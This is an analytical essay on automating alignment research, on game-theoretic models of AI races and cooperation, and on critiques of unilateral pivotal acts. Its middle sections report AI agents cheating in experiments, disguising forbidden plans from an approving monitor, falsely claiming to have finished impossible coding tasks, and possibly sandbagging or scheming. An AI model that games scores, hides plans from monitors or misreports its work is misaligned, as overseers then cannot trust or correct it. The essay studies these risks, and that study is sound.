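Carlsmith distinguishes between examining a piece of work and examining the process that produced it, and people usually rely on both. A scientist who reviews a colleague's paper, for example, normally assumes that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. An AI may instead have learned to write whatever reviewers approve of, in which case a convincing paper is weaker evidence that its conclusions are right. Reviewers would then have to find errors from the paper alone, which is harder.

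Arguments about alignment have been hard to judge even when honest humans make them. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that he and Christiano argued sincerely about alignment for ten years, and onlookers failed to work out which of them was right.

This problem is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. Carlsmith calls the easiest kind "number go up", because people only have to check whether a score improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. In what he calls normal science, people must also interpret experiments, but new data and mathematical checks expose many of their mistakes. He reserves "conceptual research" for work that nobody can test before they have to rely on it, such as an overall argument that a new type of AI is safe to deploy. People can only evaluate such work by thinking and arguing about it, and their record in comparable fields, such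 as philosophy and futurism, is much weaker. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't belong in this category because its predictions could be tested.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using a lot of it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can recover the results with the AI's help. A method that works there might also help people judge an alignment argument they couldn't assess alone. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, just as they might automate physics without first making discoveries in physics.

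Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no AI ever tries to sabotage it. Training an AI on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AIs also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. For example, an AI might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. Some mistakes are already common. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

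A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose, for illustration, people initially give a new AI a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each provide two-to-one evidence that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption about how AIs behave, so that the last nine add no evidence to the first, it falls only to 33%. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may have to combine thousands of them.

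Science usually survives errors like these because later experiments correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and their mistake killed no one. Developers who deploy a misaligned AI because of a mistaken assessment may not get a chance to correct their error.

These problems are worse if the AI is scheming. It could insert errors deliberately, or it could sandbag, doing mediocre work while appearing to do its best. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do expert alignment research may well not be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they are schemers, developers might still get useful work from them under strict controls, but he says the idea "should scare us" and that developers should look for a different plan first.

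### Fixing failures that people can measure

The strongest evidence for automation comes from the easiest kind of research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study conducted largely at Anthropic, had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten known faults in small, publicly available models. The faults included deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

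Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

On each test, the score was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

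(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the test scores by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

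For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, gave each of them up to eight hours, and received 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the comparison gave the AI an advantage, because people submitted each idea once and never saw how it performed, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, though a few rounds of revision might well have changed that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the AI's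 advantage and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

More surprisingly, the agents did about as well in thirty runs that started from a human idea as in thirty that did not. For problems like these, people may contribute most by deciding what to measure.

Another experiment came closer to the loop. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, but it was aiming directly at a high audit score. The audit covered ten known faults, and a model that does well on it may have others. The two models were also very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general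 index.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A few tried to disguise forbidden plans from the monitor that had to approve them. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from confirmed cheating. But the final review that confirmed each case used Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, so it may have had some of the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

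Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results and ran the study on its own models, although the researchers have released their code and benchmarks for the main experiments. The study supports Leike's claim for faults that people have already identified and can score with little effort, and its title doesn't go beyond that.

### Research without a score to improve

An independent test of open-ended research went much worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but that were not yet public. An agent running on Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed what the agent had written.

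The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the human authors' but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

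The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. This fits Leike's view that judging research is easier than doing it, but the criticism helped the agents little because they mostly responded by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the study.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. The questions came from general AI research, where the reviewers could easily recognise a poor paper. People could have more trouble recognising a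 failed paper in conceptual alignment research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, says the company aims to safely build an automated AI researcher and has already built an automated "research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have the full researcher by March 2028.

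OpenAI chose the definition of an intern and measured its own systems against it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that people still decide what to do, while several agents take on limited pieces of the work. The company's main figure therefore shows how much work it gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's claim is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, since an intern can be very useful on tasks that somebody else has defined and still be unable to run a project. The loop needs AI that can run a project once people stop choosing the research questions.

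### Whether capabilities research gains more

Leike recognised in 2022 that an AI able to do alignment research would be very similar to one that speeds up AI development, because day-to-day experimental work in the two fields is much the same. He expected companies to automate machine-learning research anyway, as soon as their models were good enough, in which case his plan would not change the overall pace. Carlsmith similarly argues that companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that safety researchers can add relatively little, and he thinks the benefits to safety can easily outweigh what they add.

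Neither reply shows that alignment will keep up, and Kosoy's doubt about goals that are hard to specify applies here too. Suppose agents do the measurable part of a field's work 100 times faster, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If half the work is measurable, the field goes only about twice as fast, because people still do the other half. If 90% is measurable, it goes about nine times as fast. These shares are invented, but they show how the same AI could speed up one field far more than another without anyone intending it.

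Chen and colleagues foresee a similar problem within alignment. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and was quick to test. But some of the worst faults may appear only after an AI has been working for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. Chen and colleagues suggest training AIs to predict which experiments will succeed, which would save time if the predictions were good.

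Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, adds two dangers to this asymmetry: more capable AIs speed up the development of their successors, and human oversight breaks down when there is too much work to check. He argues that together these could lead to an alignment failure from which nobody recovers. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation, but he also thinks it is extremely dangerous to attempt a huge amount of alignment research during a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

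OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share some of this concern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he published his own account of the dangers on the same weekend that the company described how AI was speeding up its work. Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. A slowdown would especially help the parts of alignment research that still depend on human judgement, since more computing power does little to speed those up.

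## How the difficulty of alignment changes the incentives to race or cooperate

A project that slows down to work on alignment loses part of its lead. How cautious it can be depends on how close its rivals are, how much the caution slows it down, and how badly it wants to keep them from winning. Researchers have studied these trade-offs with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models are useful for separating the kinds of alignment difficulty that push rivals into a race from the kinds that give them a reason to stop, though they can't predict what a real laboratory or government will do.

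### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

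A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Capability mostly determines who wins when μ is large, but when μ is small the teams are close together and one can easily get ahead by cutting corners on safety.

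Suppose everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It is indifferent when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, because the runner-up will overtake a leader that is any more careful. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader chooses complete safety.

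With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by reducing its own safety to 0.2, but winning that way would be worth only 0.2, the same as losing (0.4 × 0.5). The leader would choose complete safety if it were alone, but it gives up most of that safety because of a rival that never passes it. If enmity fell to 0.2, the same lead would be enough for complete safety. A project that planned a limited pivotal act, and convinced its rivals that it would do nothing else with its power, could therefore work more carefully.

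The average risk depends on the expected lead, which is the gap between the best team and the second best. With n teams, this gap averages μ/(n + 1). If e = 1 and μ = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The chance of disaster is therefore 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five, which matches the paper's general formula.

Complete safety lowers a team's score by one unit in this model. If alignment were harder, it might lower the score by k units, making the score c − ks. Dividing every score by k doesn't change who wins, and it gives c/k − s, which is the original model with capabilities between 0 and μ/k. Multiplying the reduction by k therefore has the same effect as dividing μ by k. If the reduction doubles, the leader in the example above can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With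 e = 1 and μ = 1, doubling the reduction raises the average two-team risk from 2/3 to 5/6, as much as adding three more teams would.

Armstrong and colleagues think people have little influence over μ because it depends mainly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to direct research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. MIRI's advice to choose alignable designs early would help for the same reason, provided those designs make precautions easier to take.

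Alignment can also be hard in a way that extra care doesn't fix. If even a team that takes every precaution fails half the time, and every other team's chance of success also halves, then all the payoffs in the model halve. The teams have no reason to behave differently, so they race exactly as before, with worse results. This happens because the model assumes that somebody always builds the AI. Difficulty has quite different effects in models where teams can decide that the prize isn't worth the risk.

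### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know less. These are the results of their formulas for two teams:

| Enmity and capability range | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

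Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close. Public knowledge is therefore less safe than private knowledge in the bottom row, where skill matters more, but safer in the middle row, where losing matters less to the teams.

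These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a "decisiveness" parameter, m, which controls how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance at m = 1 and an 88% chance at m = 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, since giving up a little safety improves a state's odds more.

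Luck also affects whether making capabilities public improves safety. When capabilities become public, states that are far apart in capability learn that they can compete less hard, while closely matched states cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6.

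They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by saying his factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States rapidly built up its own missiles, and by the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the space race began with a public and genuine demonstration by a close rival, the launch of Sputnik in 1957. A few cases chosen to illustrate a model can't test it, but the missile race does show that a state can race because it wrongly believes its rival is ahead.

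AI developers' progress is only partly public, because they publish test results only for the models they release. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about language models could create unnecessary risk, partly because experts thought transformative AI was decades away. That estimate is much less reassuring now. If developers believe that spending more on computing power reliably buys a better model, they believe the race is decisive, which makes public evidence that two of them are nearly tied especially dangerous.

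The losers' behaviour also matters if their experiments can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes the race more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its precautions and so takes fewer. This version of the model probably fits AI better than the one in which only the winner's safety counts, since a laboratory can lose control of a system without leading the race.

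### A choice between rushing and sharing

Supporters of racing often say that if we don't build advanced AI, somebody worse will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, points out that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected.

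Whether AI developers are in that position depends on the payoffs. The following game illustrates this with invented numbers. Two sides can each rush to build an AGI or take part in a careful joint project. A sole winner gets 1, the loser gets 0.2, partners get 0.7 each, and everyone gets 0 in a catastrophe. Rushing ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the joint project does so with probability q. If only one side rushes, it finishes first. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning, so each side's average payoff is 0.6 if there is no catastrophe.

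| One side's expected payoff | Other side cooperates | Other side rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 0.7(1 − q) | 0.2(1 − p) |
| **It rushes** | 1 − p | 0.6(1 − p) |

Cooperation is stable if neither partner would gain by leaving to rush. This requires 0.7(1 − q) ≥ 1 − p, where q is the chance of catastrophe from the joint project and p is the chance from rushing. So p must be at least 37% when q is 10%, and at least 65% when q is 50%.

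Mutual racing is also stable, because a side that expects its rival to rush always gets more by rushing than by waiting. With two stable outcomes, this is an assurance game, in which each side wants to do what the other does and both prefer mutual cooperation. Below the threshold, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. For example, at p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, partners get 0.63 each and racers get only 0.42 each, but a partner who leaves the partnership gets 0.7.

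Whether harder alignment makes cooperation more attractive depends on how much extra care improves the chance of success. The condition for stability can also be written as (1 − q)/(1 − p) ≥ 1/0.7, which means that the careful project must be at least 1.43 times as likely to succeed as a rushed one.

| How hard alignment is | Risk from rushing (p) | Risk from the joint project (q) | Careful success ÷ rushed success | Is cooperation stable? |
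|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy either way | 5% | 1% | 1.04 | No |
| Hard in a hurry, manageable with care | 50% | 10% | 1.8 | Yes |
| Very hard, but care helps a lot | 90% | 50% | 5 | Yes |
| Very hard, and care barely helps | 90% | 87% | 1.3 | No |

In the bottom row, both sides rush although they give themselves only a 10% chance of survival. Raising that chance to 13% isn't enough to make up for sharing the prize. So even if Yudkowsky persuaded every developer that alignment is extremely difficult, they might not pool their efforts. They would also have to believe that a slower project would do much better.

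Each side also needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. With q = 0.1, a side should cooperate only if it puts the chance that the other will cooperate at 89% or more when p = 0.4, 61% when p = 0.5, and 27% when p = 0.7. The sides can therefore cooperate despite much more suspicion when rushing is very dangerous. A better outcome for the loser would also help. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, the threshold at p = 0.5 would fall from 61% to 49%, because a side that wrongly trusted its rival would lose less.

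Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states are in an assurance game over superintelligence, which they call a "trust dilemma". They accept racing advocates' assumptions that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. But if superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces, losing control of it would be deadly to the state that built it. Rivals might also start a war to prevent its completion, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. They conclude that, given these risks, each state would hold back if it believed the other would.

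Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will. This supports their claim that states could manage with imperfect verification. But the threshold is this low because the example makes mutual restraint worth five times as much as winning alone, and someone who wants to race will dispute that ratio.

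Another of their examples shows what happens without trust. In it, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, or if researchers convinced it that the risk of losing control was really 30%. In this respect, greater alignment difficulty can substitute for better verification.

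Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good answer to people who accept both assumptions. It is weaker against a government that expects AI to bring large but gradual gains, or that thinks its engineers are too competent to lose control.

### When safety knowledge encourages risk

A leading project could try to make everyone safer by publishing what it knows about alignment. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing always helps if it makes precautions easier to take, because teams then take more of them.

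*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. In the model, when states are avoiding the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer help less than they otherwise would, and can even increase the overall danger, because states become more willing to use them. This is called risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

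Making a strong AI system safer can raise the total risk of disaster if it leads a state to deploy that system instead of a weaker, safer one. For example, a state might choose between a weak system with a 5% chance of disaster and a strong one with a 30% chance. If there is no disaster, it has a 50% chance of winning with the weak system and a 90% chance with the strong one. Winning is worth 1, losing 0.5, and disaster 0. The weak system is then worth about 0.71 and the strong one about 0.67, so the state deploys the weak one. If researchers reduce the strong system's risk to 20%, its value rises to 0.76, the state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. The research would have had to bring the strong system's risk down to 5% to leave everyone as safe as before.

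Publishing a partial solution to alignment could break up an agreement in the same way. Partners who put p at 50% and q at 10% have no reason to leave their joint project. If a new technique reduced p, the danger of rushing, to 30% but left q at 10%, each partner would do better by leaving. Both would then race, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 10% to 30%.

This argument applies only if developers are holding back to some degree. If they are already deploying the most powerful systems they can build, making those systems safer makes disasters less likely. People who think an unrestrained race is under way should therefore want alignment methods published quickly. The case for waiting is stronger if governments are about to stop a dangerous kind of development and a half-finished method would give them an excuse to let it continue. Even then, someone has to judge how complete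 the method is, and the earlier disputes over automated research show how difficult that could be.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a bigger lead is not always safer. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind in ability, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. But a fairly capable laggard in a very hostile race will gamble on a technology it doesn't understand. Helping it catch up would then reduce the shared risk, because it could compete without gambling.

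Helping a rival catch up is unattractive to a leader, so Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a deal in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a deal can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side gains more by keeping its promise than by breaking it. For AI, the leader would need discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but don't help it build the forbidden system. If Yudkowsky is right that useful abilities tend to bring dangerous ones with them, the leader may have few such discoveries to trade.

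### When the sides disagree about the danger

So far, both sides in the game of rushing and sharing have had the same estimate of p. With q still at 10%, one side (the pessimist) might instead think that rushing has a 60% chance of catastrophe, while the other (the optimist) thinks it has a 20% chance.

The optimist expects 0.63 from the joint project and 0.8 from leaving it, so it leaves and rushes. The pessimist would prefer to cooperate, since it expects only 0.4 from leaving. But it can see that the optimist will rush, and in that case it expects 0.24 from racing and 0.08 from waiting. So it races too, although it thinks they will probably all die.

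Persuading the optimist that the risk is 40% would make cooperation stable, while persuading the pessimist that it is 90% would change nothing. Arguments and demonstrations meant to make a race less likely should therefore be designed for the most confident developer capable of winning, which may be hard to reach. The problem grows with the number of developers. If there are ten, and each independently has a 10% chance of estimating the risk to be below the level at which it would cooperate, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

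Each side could also believe that its own rush would be fairly safe and the other's reckless. Both would then leave the joint project, and each would have an extra reason to stop the other from winning. This kind of disagreement may be the hardest to resolve, because a developer that trusts its own engineers can accept every general argument that alignment is hard and still believe that its own project is an exception.

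The pessimist can sometimes secure the optimist's cooperation by accepting a smaller share. Suppose the partners can split their combined 1.4 unequally. The optimist will stay for 0.89, which leaves 0.51 for the pessimist. After allowing for the 10% risk, the pessimist's share is worth 0.46, which is better than the 0.4 it expects from leaving and much better than the 0.24 it expects from a race. But the optimist would have to honour the bargain after the AGI exists. Giving a larger share to whoever is least worried also gives everyone a reason to understate their worry.

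A laggard has the opposite temptation, because it gains if it can frighten the leader into slowing down. The leader therefore has reason to discount the laggard's warnings, even sincere ones. An experiment that both sides can repeat is more useful than a warning, since neither has to take the other's word for the result. This strengthens Carlsmith's case for using automated research to gather evidence of danger, even if that research can't solve alignment.

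States might agree on the probability of a disaster but disagree about how bad it would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do, since democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. Evidence about military casualties is weak support for this conclusion, especially for a disaster that would kill the autocrats too.

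### Stopping as a third choice

If taking more care barely improves the odds of alignment, a joint project isn't much better than a race. The two sides might do better to agree not to build the AGI at all.

In the same illustrative game, suppose each side receives 0.4 if both halt. This is less than partners get when their project succeeds, because a halt gives up the benefits of AGI, but nobody dies. Halting is then better than the joint project whenever q is above about 43%, and neither side gains by rushing if p is at least 60%. With q at 50%, the joint project is stable only if p is at least 65%, so a halt would be better for both sides and slightly easier to maintain. A halt is also much better when p is 90% and q is 87%, and neither side would give up 0.4 for a rush worth 0.1. However, a race would also remain stable, because a side that halts while its rival rushes still loses.

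On these numbers, the two sides can go through three stages as alignment gets harder. They race while alignment is easy, have a reason to share a project once careful work is much safer than rushing, and have a reason to stop when even careful work is likely to fail.

A temporary halt could be worth more than 0.4 if people used the time well. Let p be 80% and q be 50%. Suppose a halt has an 80% chance of lasting until research has reduced q to 10%, and otherwise collapses into a race. The halt is then worth about 0.53, compared with 0.35 for starting the joint project immediately. If researchers learned nothing during the halt and the partners then started the project anyway, the halt would be worth only about 0.30. The value of waiting therefore depends on whether more time would help people solve alignment.

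*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) analyses a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which removes the risk but slows the state down. The benefit of winning safely is set at 1, and the most important variable, C, is the harm from losing control on the same scale.

Their formulas give two thresholds. For equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, they work out as follows:

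- If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%, and the possible harm is too small to deter it.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. This is an assurance game, and Roussel and colleagues call it the world of "Trust".
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

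If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that winning gives only 70% of the full advantage, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about whether racing would lead to superintelligence also lowers them.

Unequal states can end up in what the paper calls "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale and the other settings unchanged, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader pauses because it already expects to win and doesn't want to add to the danger. The laggard races because its chance of winning is only 12% if both states pause, and racing raises it to about 38%. The laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gambles for a similar reason.

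Roussel and colleagues fix the risk from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. Putting 50% into the same formulas for equally matched states lowers the first threshold to about zero and raises the second to about 73. So if alignment is much harder than they assume, almost any concern about losing control is enough to make a mutual pause stable, but a state that expects its rival to race will hardly ever pause. The second threshold is so high because, in this model, a state that takes more risk also moves faster, so a pausing state would have less than a 1% chance of beating a reckless rival of equal ability.

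Their "pause" is also less strict than a permanent halt, because both states continue towards superintelligence with full precautions and one eventually wins without any risk. This assumes that enough care solves alignment, and MIRI is pessimistic about that. If careful development could also fail, a pause that ended with somebody building a superintelligence would be worth less, and the states would have more reason to prolong it.

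Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would move states towards cooperation. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and government actions such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence about what a government would give up. One of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, lasted little more than a year before his successor revoked it. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge omissions, including differing beliefs about the risk, more than two players, and an option between racing and pausing.

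RAND, an American policy research organisation, has also published models of the race. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misalignment and misuse could create the conditions for states to cooperate in preventing AGI's spread. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that developers earn before anyone reaches AGI. The illustrative game omits these returns, which make halting more expensive: a company or country that halts immediately gives up the income from its next model, for protection from a catastrophe that may be years away. Including them would reduce the 0.4 that each side receives for halting in the game. If it fell to 0.3, the danger from rushing would have to reach 70%, instead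 of 60%, before a halt was stable.

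## What happens when one project plans to act alone

In the race models, a leading team can be careful only if its rivals don't mind losing too much. A team that plans to shut its rivals down when it wins gives them a strong reason to mind losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling the enmity between the teams can halve the leader's safety level. Critch objects to pivotal acts largely because of effects like this one, which can begin years before anybody has an AGI.

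### What the intention costs

Critch wrote in 2022 that he had heard the same argument from dozens of people, and that he had met at least a dozen who were not joking. He reconstructs it in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless somebody aligns it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually and cause extinction.
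3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other projects' hardware.

He accepts the first two steps, but in the second he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". The third step then no longer follows, because if the world can allow the other projects to continue, it can also stop them. The first group could show influential outsiders what its technology can do, and they could then help to regulate everyone.

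This refutes the argument as Critch states it, but a defender can repair the argument by adding the premise that no government will act in time. Yudkowsky more or less believes that, so he and Critch disagree mainly about whether any government will.

Critch's other objection would apply even if the argument were sound. A project that plans to use force has to hire people who will tolerate a very hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. They will find it hard to collaborate with outsiders in good faith, and other institutions won't want to work with them. As the team grows, its members will no longer know one another well. Some will leave for other employers, and those who stay may read newcomers' ordinary opinions as a sign of disloyalty. If the project gets a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence.

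In his second post, Critch adds that a chief executive might worry about employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good. Such an employee may have their own idea of what that is, and may leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive.

Rivals will hear about the plan, if only from people who change jobs. They may fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. They may also race harder so that their own theory of alignment gets used instead.

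These are predictions about how people behave, and Critch had no example to test them on. As far as he could tell, none of the successful laboratories wanted to perform a pivotal act. I find the prediction about rivals the most convincing, because it requires only that they learn of the plan and believe it. But a laboratory can't remove its rivals' fear by renouncing the plan, since a company with an AGI could change its mind.

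Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or a country developing one recklessly, but he objects to AGI companies planning to build these weapons themselves. Most people want the police to be able to break down a door, but would be alarmed if a locksmith planned to. There is also a technical reason to keep such weapons separate from AGI development. If an AGI designs the attack, or even recommends it, its operators have to trust it about an enormous intervention when it may be deceiving them.

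### The same change by many hands

Critch still wants the world to change course. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* separates the result from the way people reach it. His example of a result is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices is ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Imposing this system on everyone would be a pivotal act if one institution did it alone, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of the system.

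Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could make such a change alone, but he concludes that if it is that dangerous for a single actor to do the whole job, nobody should advocate it. He argues that a process can happen piece by piece, so the whole world doesn't change at once and nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult and does not claim that humanity will manage it. He also asks readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, though he says that supporting this assumption would take many more details.

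Yudkowsky responded by asking how secure "way more secure" was, who would operate the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He said he talks about burning all the GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, whereas a vague plan sounds milder than it is. This is a fair criticism of the emitter example, but it applies less well to Critch's general point, because a frightening power may be less dangerous if it is held by several governments that watch one another than if it is held by one company.

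Other readers considered whether the immune system could be built. One, who builds hardware and software systems for a living, pointed out that non-nuclear pulse weapons still seem to rely on explosives, so responding to a false alarm would amount to firing a missile at the suspected AI's location, which could be in China or Russia.

The same commenter then sketched a design that would be hard to hack. Many computers would inspect internet traffic and report to a supervisor machine with no connection to the wider internet. Each could send only short alerts in a fixed format, through a separate and very simple device, and a regular signal that it was still working. People would review every alert before anybody acted on it. An attacker who took over an inspecting computer could send false alerts or suppress real ones, but could not easily reach the supervisor.

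The remaining problem is that nobody knows what traffic from a rogue AI looks like. Another reader described four possibilities, all of them bad. An imprecise detector would shut down everything if it triggered easily, and would miss a careful AI if it didn't. A precise detector that never needed updates would require someone to have permanently solved a very hard problem on the first attempt. A precise detector that did get updates would give a rogue AI a new target, the people who write them.

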